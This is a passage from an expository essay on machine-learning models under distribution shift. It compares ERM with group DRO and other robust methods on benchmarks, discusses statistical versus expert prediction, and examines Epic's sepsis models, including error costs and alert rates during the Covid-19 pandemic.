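### Shifts between known groups

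*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compares ERM with group DRO, which minimises the average loss in the worst of several named groups. It uses three tasks in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The CelebA task is to tell blond hair from dark in pictures of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions.

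With ordinary settings, group DRO helped little on two of the three tasks. Large networks can fit every training case almost perfectly, and once the loss is close to zero in every group, there is nothing left for group DRO to improve. On CelebA, ERM and group DRO both classified 41.1% of the worst group correctly in testing. Sagawa and colleagues then penalised large weights or stopped training early so that the networks could no longer fit every case. Under these limits, doing well on the common groups lowered accuracy on the rare ones with ERM, but not with group DRO. The table gives the test results after a search for good settings. Upweighting is a simpler method that draws training cases equally often from each group.

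| | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, upweighting | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Compared with ERM, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. On Waterbirds, group DRO would be more accurate overall than ERM if more than about 11% of deployment cases came from ERM's worst group and the rest followed the training mix. Upweighting achieved most of the worst-group gain on the two image tasks but did slightly worse than ERM on MultiNLI.

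The design suited group DRO well because every test group also occurred in training and the researchers knew each training case's group. They also used worst-group accuracy on validation cases to decide when to stop training.

### Shifts to new domains

A hospital that buys a model from elsewhere has a harder problem, because its patients may differ from every group in the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested nine methods on this kind of problem. They used seven image datasets, each with several domains (sources such as different cameras or drawing styles), and withheld one domain at a time for testing. Every method used the same networks and the same 20 random trials for choosing its settings. On real images, the methods also used the same data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes). They repeated the whole study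 three times and trained 45,900 networks.

| Cases used to choose the settings | ERM | Group DRO | Invariant risk minimisation | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Whole training domains, withheld in turn | 63.8% | 61.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Cases from the test domain | 68.9% | 68.4% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM's average by a full point, however the researchers chose the settings, and group DRO scored below ERM every time. Their ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, by 0.8 to 2 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the older methods might also improve with the same larger networks and stronger augmentation.

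They also doubted whether some of their datasets were realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect cartoons to train on. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in actual applications. The table shows four of them. Scores are accuracies, except for the animal photographs, where the score is averaged over species so that rare animals count as much as common ones.

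| Dataset and shift | ERM, no shift | ERM, shifted | Group DRO, shifted | Invariant risk minimisation, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour images, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 | 64.2 |
| Animal photographs, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 23.9 | 15.1 |
| Program code, new projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 | 66.3 |

Group DRO trailed ERM on nine of the ten datasets, though on the tumour images the gap was small compared with the variation between repeated runs. It beat ERM only on the toxic comments, by 14 points. Koh and colleagues class only this dataset as a pure change in group proportions, with every group present in training. The tasks Sagawa and colleagues used were of the same kind. When the test domain is new, such as an unseen hospital or camera, group DRO concentrates on the hardest training domain, which may have little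 in common with the new one.

On the toxic comments, two other methods, invariant risk minimisation and CORAL (which makes a network represent all domains alike), both beat ERM by about 10 points. Koh and colleagues attribute these gains to training both on the minority comments more often, rather than to the methods themselves.

### Newer models and newer tests

The strongest recent result for robust training is on tabular data, the form of most patient records. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) studied TabPFN, a network pretrained on many tables that predicts new cases from labelled examples. They fine-tuned the same 8,320 parameters, 0.016% of the model, once with ERM and once with group DRO. Across five datasets on subjects such as credit default and taxi trips, worst-group accuracy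 averaged 47.9% without fine-tuning, 47.3% after ERM and 72.6% after group DRO. Four other pretrained models gained 15 to 22 points from group DRO.

This confirms what Sagawa and colleagues found and extends it to training without true group labels. Kim and colleagues sorted training cases with the same outcome into clusters and treated each cluster as a group. A hospital that doesn't know which patients its model will perform poorly on could do the same.

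The result needs some caution, partly because Kim and colleagues developed the method they tested. They also report mean accuracy with every group weighted equally, however rare. This mean rose from 73.8% to 79.3%, but that doesn't show how the method would perform if the mix of cases stayed as it was in training. The method can also lower worst-group accuracy. On income data from Massachusetts, it fell from 77.0% with plain TabPFN to 70.9% with the robust method. Plain TabPFN had no group with very low accuracy there, so robust training may have had little to improve.

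In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine pretrained models on predicting loan repayment, voting and lead in children's blood. They report that AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under shift and conclude that every model got worse, although one of their comparisons includes models that improved slightly. Models that did better on familiar data generally did better on shifted data too, which supports using ordinary tests to choose between such models. But they did not include robust training, so their results don't show whether it would have helped. In the loan data, the outcome rate shifted, and AUC can miss the errors that such a shift causes.

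For shifts to new domains, recent results are mostly consistent with those of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares methods of recognising people's activities from phone sensors. In one of its two settings, no alternative to ERM was significantly better and several were significantly worse. In the other, none differed significantly from ERM. The strongest alternative, ERM++, scored 0.8 points higher than ERM on average and about 2 points higher on two of the networks.

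ERM can also fail in a way that better tuning doesn't fix. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines provenance shift, where training data come from several sources and the relation between source and label changes in deployment. A model can then learn to recognise the source instead of what it should predict, much like the hip-fracture model that recognised scanners. Under this shift, ERM's worst-group accuracy stayed poor throughout training. Even stopping at the best point, which could be identified only from the test data, did not produce a satisfactory model.

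Older benchmarks are harder to interpret for large pretrained models, because the models' training data may include similar material. CLIP, for example, was trained on a huge collection of captioned images. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) divides benchmark images by how closely CLIP matched them with the correct label before any further training. Methods that start from CLIP did well on the closely matched images and much worse on the rest. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore mean that the pretraining data already covered the supposedly new domain.

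### Choosing settings without seeing the test data

Every method has settings, such as how strongly to penalise large weights. Developers usually choose them by testing on held-out cases, which may favour the wrong model if the data distribution shifts.

In Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, colour is a good clue to the label in training but misleads in testing. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on held-out training cases, ERM was right 52.0% of the time and invariant risk minimisation 51.8%. When they used cases from the test domain, the figures were 58.5% and 70.2%. The invariant method could therefore do much better than ERM, but the settings that achieved this could not be identified from the training data, because a model that relies on colour scores well on held-out cases with the same colour pattern.

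One remedy is to withhold whole domains, so that validation also involves a shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that this usually gave worse results than pooling held-out cases from all the training domains. Koh and colleagues found that validating on separate domains did as well as pooling or better. They suggest that the difference may arise because their datasets tend to have many more domains, and more similar ones. The animal photographs, for instance, come from 323 cameras, so a few withheld cameras are probably a fair sample of new ones. A developer with data from only four hospitals has much less evidence of what a new hospital will be like.

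Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested the remedy again on images and on texts that express opinions. Choosing settings by performance on withheld domains had no consistent advantage. Zaveri then tried a combined rule, which keeps the 16 best candidates on pooled validation cases and picks the one with the highest mean score minus standard deviation across withheld domains, but it produced no reliable gain either. Zaveri notes that the results do not prove the methods equivalent.

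The usual selection rule may also make robust methods look worse than they are. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) reports the accuracy of every trained model, including those that weren't selected. Among the methods that try to correct for differences between domains, the rule excluded many models that did very well under shift. It had little such effect on the standard method. However, a hospital that can't identify the settings that produce these better models in advance won't benefit from them.

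### Popular criteria on simple data

Poor selection is not the only reason robust methods fail. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, tested them on three versions of Colored MNIST in which they knew exactly how the data arose. They began with a limit on what any model can do when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. If t records whether a case belongs to training or deployment, and α is the smaller of the two shares, then

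training error + deployment error ≥ I(y; t | x)/(1 − α).

The errors here are measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones. I(y; t | x) is the information t gives about the outcome once the input is known, so it is zero if the relation between input and outcome hasn't changed.

Suppose 80% of patients with a certain record are ill in training and 20% in deployment, with equal numbers of these patients in both. The right side is then about 0.39. A model that reports an 80% chance of illness has no error in training and an error of 0.83 in deployment, while a model that reports 50% has an error of 0.19 in both. The model that fits the training data is better if nothing changes, but the cautious one is better if the relation reverses.

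To do well in deployment, a model has to discard whatever is unstable, and researchers have proposed several criteria for finding it. Federici and colleagues compared these three, along with one that discards information without regard to where the data came from:

- **Independence:** what the model extracts from a case contains no information about which environment the case came from.
- **Sufficiency:** given what the model extracts, the probability of each outcome is the same in every environment. Invariant risk minimisation aims at this.
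- **Separation:** among cases with the same outcome, what the model extracts has the same distribution in every environment.

On the original Colored MNIST, both sufficiency and separation reduced the test error. Only sufficiency did well when some digits were more common in some environments, and only separation did well when some labels were. No criterion was best on all three versions, although they differ by a single added dependence. A developer who combined records from hospitals with sepsis rates of 7.1% and 2.2% might face the case where label frequencies differ, in which sufficiency, the criterion behind invariant risk minimisation, is the wrong one.

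Choosing the right criterion was not enough either. Because the data were simple, Federici and colleagues could optimise each criterion directly and compare the result with that of the algorithm used in practice. Invariant risk minimisation ended far from the optimum on both modified versions, including the one for which sufficiency was the right criterion, which they attribute to approximations in the algorithm. This helps explain why robust methods so often fail to beat ERM on real images, where the developer knows much less about how the data arose.

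### What accuracy leaves out

The experiments show that ERM is not dominant, even for people who count every error equally. Group DRO makes fewer errors than ERM if many deployment cases resemble waterbirds on land. Group DRO isn't dominant either, because it makes more errors than ERM when the mix of cases stays the same and on most shifts to new domains. ERM is a sensible default for shifts to new domains when accuracy is the aim and nobody knows what will change.

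ERM's good results are also weaker evidence for assuming stationarity than they appear. Koh and colleagues chose ERM's settings on validation sets with their own distribution shift, such as photographs from cameras not used in training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz varied the crops and colours of their training images, which prepares a model for other cameras and lighting. Both teams minimised the average training loss but used what they knew about possible shifts.

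Accuracy also doesn't measure which kinds of errors a model makes. On the tumour images, ERM made about 29.7 errors per 100 images and group DRO 31.6. Suppose, using invented splits, that ERM missed 20 tumours and raised 9.7 false alarms, while group DRO missed 15 tumours and raised 16.6 false alarms. If a missed tumour costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, ERM's errors cost 209.7 and group DRO's cost 166.6. With other splits, ERM would have the lower cost as well as the higher accuracy, so its higher accuracy doesn't settle which model a hospital should use.

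A brief search found few experiments that combine unequal costs with a shift, though others may exist. Volk and Singer (2021), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Learning in Neural Networks for Misclassification Cost Problems*, scored networks by the total cost of their errors. Among cases with similar predicted probabilities, their algorithm adjusts the loss function where the proportions of the two classes differ between the training and test data. On several datasets, it produced lower costs than the alternatives they tried. In the stock-ordering study by Li and colleagues, the better robust method depended on both the costs and the shift.

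The CelebA results allow a rough calculation of the combined effect of error costs and distribution shift. Suppose ERM and group DRO are both least accurate on blond men, and misclassifying a blond man costs more than misclassifying anyone else.

| Blond men's share of deployment cases | Group DRO is cheaper if an error on one costs more than |
|---|---|
| 0.85%, as in training | 6.7 times as much as other errors |
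| 2% | 2.8 times as much |
| 5% | 1.1 times as much |

ERM is the better choice when costs are equal and there is no shift. A cost ratio of 7 would reverse that even without a shift, and a ratio of 3 would do so if the group's share rose to 2%. Mistakes about hair colour are harmless, but the same calculation applies to a rare group of patients whose illness is especially dangerous to miss.

Worst-group accuracy already captures part of this. Kim and colleagues define their groups partly by outcome, so a model that misses most defaulters scores low even if defaulters are rare. Part of the gain from robust training may come from predicting the rare outcome more often, as a lender would want if missed defaults were expensive. A lender who knew the costs could get that effect without robust training by setting a suitable threshold, so it would be useful to test how much of the 25-point gain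 remains when ERM uses such a threshold. The score that Flores and colleagues propose, which takes a cost ratio and a range of outcome rates, would suit that comparison.

The three older benchmarks also require an answer for every case, so they don't test the option of referring doubtful patients.

### The experimenter's choice of shift

In a controlled experiment, researchers can train two methods on identical data, change one thing and attribute the difference in results to it. But a fall in accuracy after a shift in the data may not be due to the shift, because the new cases may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat, which grows more densely in some regions, making the individual heads harder for any model to pick out. Where they could, they also trained a model partly on data from the test regions. On the wheat images, this model scored 63.3% and the one without such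 data scored 49.6%, so most of the difficulty did not come from the new images themselves.

Koh and colleagues trained models to predict whether a person stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. The models did much worse for some racial groups and places than for others, but training specifically on those groups or places did not help. The difference seems to come from noisier data rather than a distribution shift, so robust training is unlikely to correct it.

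Koh and colleagues left that dataset out of WILDS, along with others in which the shift did little damage, because they wanted a benchmark on which methods could improve. This is reasonable for developing methods, but it makes large losses look more typical than they may be. Results varied more across the 14 datasets in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), where the shift was catastrophic for accuracy in some and negligible or benign in others. A method that helps with one shift may also not help with another. Koh and colleagues cite one that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

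An experimenter can refute dominance with a single shift she chooses. Showing that a method is a sensible default also requires knowing how often each kind of shift occurs, which her experiments don't measure. Group DRO trailed ERM on nine of the ten WILDS datasets, but that doesn't mean a hospital has a 90% chance of doing better with ERM. If the hospital's main risk is that a group of patients it already treats will become more common, the most relevant dataset is the one where Group DRO did not trail ERM.

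## The record of predictors in use

The strongest observational support for projecting past rates into the future comes from comparisons of simple statistical rules with expert judgement. In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of men on parole from three Illinois prisons. He scored each man on 21 facts, such as his age, his offence and whether he had held a job, giving one point for each favourable fact. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

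Prison psychiatrists also predicted how the men would behave. Recht gives the results for two of them.

| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |
| Psychiatrist A | 85% | 30% |
| Psychiatrist B | 80% | 51% |

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, say the study involved 3,000 men and three psychiatrists, not the 1,000 men and two psychiatrists that Recht reports. They attribute the smaller number of men to an error in a 1954 book. They also report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the points at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and that they left many cases undecided.

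A parole board also needs to know how bad each kind of error is. About 14% of the men Burgess's points favoured broke parole. If the board considered a violation more than about six times as bad as holding a man who would have kept the rules, it should on average have held even these men, and the prediction would not have changed any decisions. The board could still have used the points with a stricter cut-off. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed a new offence, so releasing that group was the better choice unless an offence was more than 67 times as bad as needless detention.

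Later comparisons mostly came out the same way. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, collected 136 studies of health and behaviour. By Recht's account, statistical rules were clearly better in 46% of them, experts in under 6%, and the two were about equal in 48%. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues compared 48 predictions in 2006 and found that 52% favoured the rules, 10% favoured the experts, and 38% were about equal. Accounts differ on what counts as "clearly better". Recht puts the margin for the 136 studies at about five percentage points, while Grove and Meehl give the example of 60% correct against 50%.

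These results are impressive because the experts in most of the 136 studies had all the information the rule used and more. Grove and Meehl looked for a common feature, such as a field or type of expert, in the eight studies favouring experts and found none.

But the studies measured accuracy by hit rates, correlations and similar statistics, which ignore the cost of each error. Grove and Meehl also excluded some comparisons in which experts could decline to predict and the rule could not, since the experts might have avoided the hardest cases. This makes the comparison of predictions fairer, but it leaves out the option of declining, which counted most against assuming stationarity in the screening example. The totals also don't show how many of the rules were applied to a population unlike the one they were derived from.

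### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book began this line of research, gave an example of what a rule can miss. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so an actuarial table gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will put the chance near zero. Meehl accepted that experts sometimes notice such things, but he insisted on counting how often they are right when they say a case is different, and on ignoring them if the table has the better record.

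Such a count can mislead if it weighs all errors equally, because an expert who is less accurate than a rule can still be worth consulting. Suppose a rule clears 1,000 low scorers, of whom 10 are ill. A doctor thinks 30 of the 1,000 look unwell and treats them, and three of those 30 turn out to be ill. She has missed seven illnesses and treated 27 people needlessly, so she has made 34 errors to the rule's 10. But with the costs from the screening example, her errors cost 970 and the rule's cost 1,000. If she referred the 30 patients instead of treating them, the total would be 820.

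*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) presents a way to find the patients for whom doctors' judgement can improve an algorithm's predictions. The method groups cases that no algorithm in a chosen class can usefully tell apart, then tests whether experts' predictions still track the outcomes within each group. If they do, the experts must be using information the algorithms don't have, perhaps from examining the patient. In diagnosing collapsed lungs from X-rays, doctors did not beat the algorithms on average, but their judgement improved the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. A hospital could identify these patients in advance, although it would have to assume that the doctors' advantage in past cases would continue.

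### Why averages favour the rule

Recht argues that statistical rules win these contests almost by definition. His argument has five steps:

1. The rule and the expert receive the same data x about each person, and people with the same data must receive the same prediction.
2. A judge scores each prediction p against the outcome y with a function S(p, y), fixed in advance, and compares forecasters by their average score.
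3. If nₓ of the N people have data x, and a fraction qₓ of them have the outcome, the average score is

   Σ over x of (nₓ/N) × [qₓ S(p(x), 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(p(x), 0)].

4. The best prediction for each group therefore depends only on qₓ and S.
5. Nobody knows qₓ in advance, but if the new people resemble the old ones, the past rate is a good estimate of it.

Steps 1 to 4 are simple algebra and don't assume that anything stays the same. The formula uses the rates among the people on whom the judge tests the forecasters, so the best rule uses deployment rates. Only step 5 assumes stationarity, by replacing those rates with training rates. The argument explains why a rule based on past rates does so well when this assumption holds, but gives no reason to believe that it holds. Recht himself says that experience often shows the assumption to be unsafe.

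The argument covers unequal error costs as well as counts, because Recht allows S to be a cost. A hospital can enter the costs from the screening example, and the best statistical rule then follows the cost thresholds given earlier. Unequal costs change which statistical rule is best, but an expert with the same data still has no advantage over that rule.

Unequal costs make averaging more controversial. A policy with a cost of 1 for each of a million patients has the same average cost as one with a cost of a million for a single patient and zero for the others. A hospital that judges a model by its worst ward, or by whether it ever causes an irreparable error, isn't using an average, so Recht's argument doesn't apply. High-cost errors also require very precise estimates of qₓ, for the same reason that they require very long error-free test records.

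Recht adds that if outcomes become completely unlike past experience, neither the clinician nor the actuary can predict them. This resembles Reichenbach's premise that no method succeeds in a world without uniformity, and it has the same weakness when people can abstain. A clinician who can't predict what will happen to her patients may still notice that a tool has started to behave strangely, and switch it off.

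### A sepsis model with a poor target

A deployed model can perform poorly for reasons unrelated to distribution shift, and the first Epic sepsis model is an example. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to IHPI, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 at Michigan in their 2021 validation. The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis and 6,128 stays without it, or about seven false alarms for each sepsis case flagged.

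Even this overstates the benefit, because doctors had already recognised many of those cases. Only 183 of the septic patients the tool identified had not received antibiotics in time. If only the alerts for those patients could have helped, there were 37 unhelpful alerts for each of them. In that case, the tool was worth using only if the benefit of reaching one such patient sooner outweighed the time staff spent on the other 37 alerts.

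Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed the fall in AUC on the way Epic had defined the outcome, rather than on differences between Michigan's patients and Epic's. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. An alert would be most valuable for patients whom doctors overlook, but a model with this target has little chance to learn about them.

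Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that a sepsis model had an AUC of 0.62 when they included every score from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they excluded scores from after doctors had recognised the illness. The model and the hospital were the same both times, so a shift in the patient population can't explain the difference. Tjandra says in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (Smith) that including the later scores can make a model look strong without showing that it would help clinicians. Robust training wouldn't have solved this problem, but restricting the test to scores from before treatment would have revealed it.

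Newer models have similar problems with their targets. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* evaluates a model trained in a single American health system. The definition of sepsis substantially affected how well the model ranked patients, how many of its alerts were right and how much warning it gave.

Even Sepsis-3, a widely used definition of sepsis, may put the onset too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. The second Epic model typically gave 7.3 hours' warning of Sepsis-3 at Michigan but only 1.9 at Emory. If the eight cases are representative, many of Emory's correct alerts came after a clinician would have wanted to start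 treatment.

### A sepsis model in the pandemic

The data distribution for the Epic model clearly shifted in the spring of 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts before and after each health system's first case of Covid-19.

| Week, relative to the first Covid-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
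|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the increase came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left them with fewer and sicker patients. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 while the number of patients fell to 6,634, the share of patients with an alert would still have risen from 9% to 14%. The other seven percentage points came from 410 additional alerts a day, or about 17 per hospital.

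Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so these figures don't show whether the model made more errors. They point out that even correct alerts may have been less useful than before, because hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis and Covid-19 is viral. Alerts also took time from staff who had very little to spare. The shift may therefore have changed the costs as well as the patients. If a shortage of nurses doubles the cost of checking a patient, the threshold for an alert should rise, even if the model's probabilities remain correct.

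The University of Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after it admitted its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses had reported getting too many. A simple automatic check on the share of patients with an alert might have prompted a review sooner. In the eight weeks before the first case, the average share stayed at 9% or 10%, so 15% was already well outside the normal range. A hospital can't use this check alone to decide whether to pause the tool, because that decision depends on how many septic patients the tool would have found. Staff could have estimated that number by examining small random samples of patients with and without alerts.

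### The same sensitivity at different costs

In their 2026 study of the second version, Wong and colleagues set the cut-off at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. They did this to make the systems comparable, but a hospital that adopted the same target would get very different results depending on its patients.

| Health system | Alerts that were correct | False alarms for each case found |
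|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 13% | 6.7 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 26% | 2.8 |
| Emory | 25% | 3.0 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 20% | 4.0 |

If the benefit of finding a case is five times the harm of a false alarm, alerts at this cut-off would be better than no alerts in three of the systems but worse in Michigan's. The model still ranks Michigan's patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82, so the problem would be the cut-off. A higher one would miss more cases but might reduce false alarms enough to make the alerts worthwhile. If the benefit were ten times the harm, alerts at the original cut-off would be better than no alerts in all four systems.

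The differences between the systems probably have several causes. Sepsis that starts in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that patients already have on arrival, and only 39% of Michigan's cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% of Emory's. A hospital can't change where its cases begin, but it can measure the accuracy of its alerts and choose a cut-off that suits its own error costs.

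Epic also recommended ignoring the second version's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because it found that they varied too much. Abstaining in this way avoids some unreliable predictions, but doctors can't use the tool for patients who become septic very early. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan for this reason. Abstaining does little harm only if someone examines those patients promptly, and a faster blood test might help them more than a better model.

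### How long a model stays accurate

The second version also provides some of the best evidence for assuming stationarity within one hospital. Each health system tuned the model on its own earlier patients, then used it on later ones for two to 17 months. Sepsis rates stayed in line with past rates, and the AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, about as good as Epic's own tests had suggested. The original model, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Tuning may account for only part of the improvement, because Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed earlier design problems. A single AUC for each health system also can't show whether accuracy fell during the study.

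Over longer periods, models can become badly wrong. EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model described earlier, overestimated British and Irish patients' risk of death by a factor of about 1.4 in 2001 and 2.7 in 2011. A surgeon who refused to operate above a fixed predicted risk would have turned away more and more patients who could safely have had surgery. Comparing predicted and actual deaths each year would have revealed the problem. Dividing every prediction by the latest ratio of predicted to actual deaths would have corrected the average, though not necessarily each patient's risk.

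Recht believes such deterioration is common. He writes that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy in practice, and that technology companies constantly retrain theirs for this reason. He also says that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. For this last claim, he cites a study of how long clinical guideline recommendations remain valid. That is weak evidence about predictive models, because a better treatment can make a recommendation outdated while the risk score behind it remains just as accurate.

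Conditions can also differ between the wards of one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compares nine services at a single institution. In the emergency department, 95% of the clinical variables were significantly associated with sepsis, compared with 38% in intensive care. Some of this difference could reflect sample size, since smaller samples produce fewer statistically significant results. Scores with fixed rules were worse at identifying sepsis in the services where their variables were less informative, while machine-learning models were more stable. The developers had trained those models on patients from the whole hospital, so the training data already included the variation between wards.

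A tool can be useful even when its accuracy varies. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies of mortality and links the introduction of alerts to a 19% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). It found no clear difference in admissions to intensive care. Hospitals that introduced alerts may also have improved their sepsis care in other ways, so the alerts may not account for the whole reduction. But the result makes it hard to argue that hospitals should give up such tools until they can rule out every shift in the data.

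### Cases and errors missing from the record

Published cases are a poor guide to how often predictors fail. A hospital whose model works as expected has little reason to write a paper about it, while a widely used tool that misses two-thirds of its cases makes news. The record is also biased in the other direction, because hospitals that publish evaluations have researchers who watch their models closely and may correct problems that would go unnoticed elsewhere. The four-system study covered nine hospitals. By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals that used the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

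Data on costs are even harder to find. The 2021 validation counted missed cases and false alarms but not the harm they did. The pandemic study counted alerts without checking whether they were correct. The 2026 study recorded deaths but did not test whether the model affected them. Anyone who wants to know whether relying on these models was better than the alternatives has to supply the costs, as in the calculations above.

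The most harmful errors may not appear in the data. In the 2026 study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If the model gave a septic patient a low score and the doctors also missed the illness, the study recorded the patient as not having sepsis and counted the low score as correct. Alerts can distort the figures in the opposite direction, because a doctor who responds to one by ordering cultures and antibiotics makes the patient more likely to meet the definition. Wong and colleagues found no sign that sepsis rates changed after the new model was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. To find the patients everyone missed, doctors would have to review a random sample of untreated patients' records.
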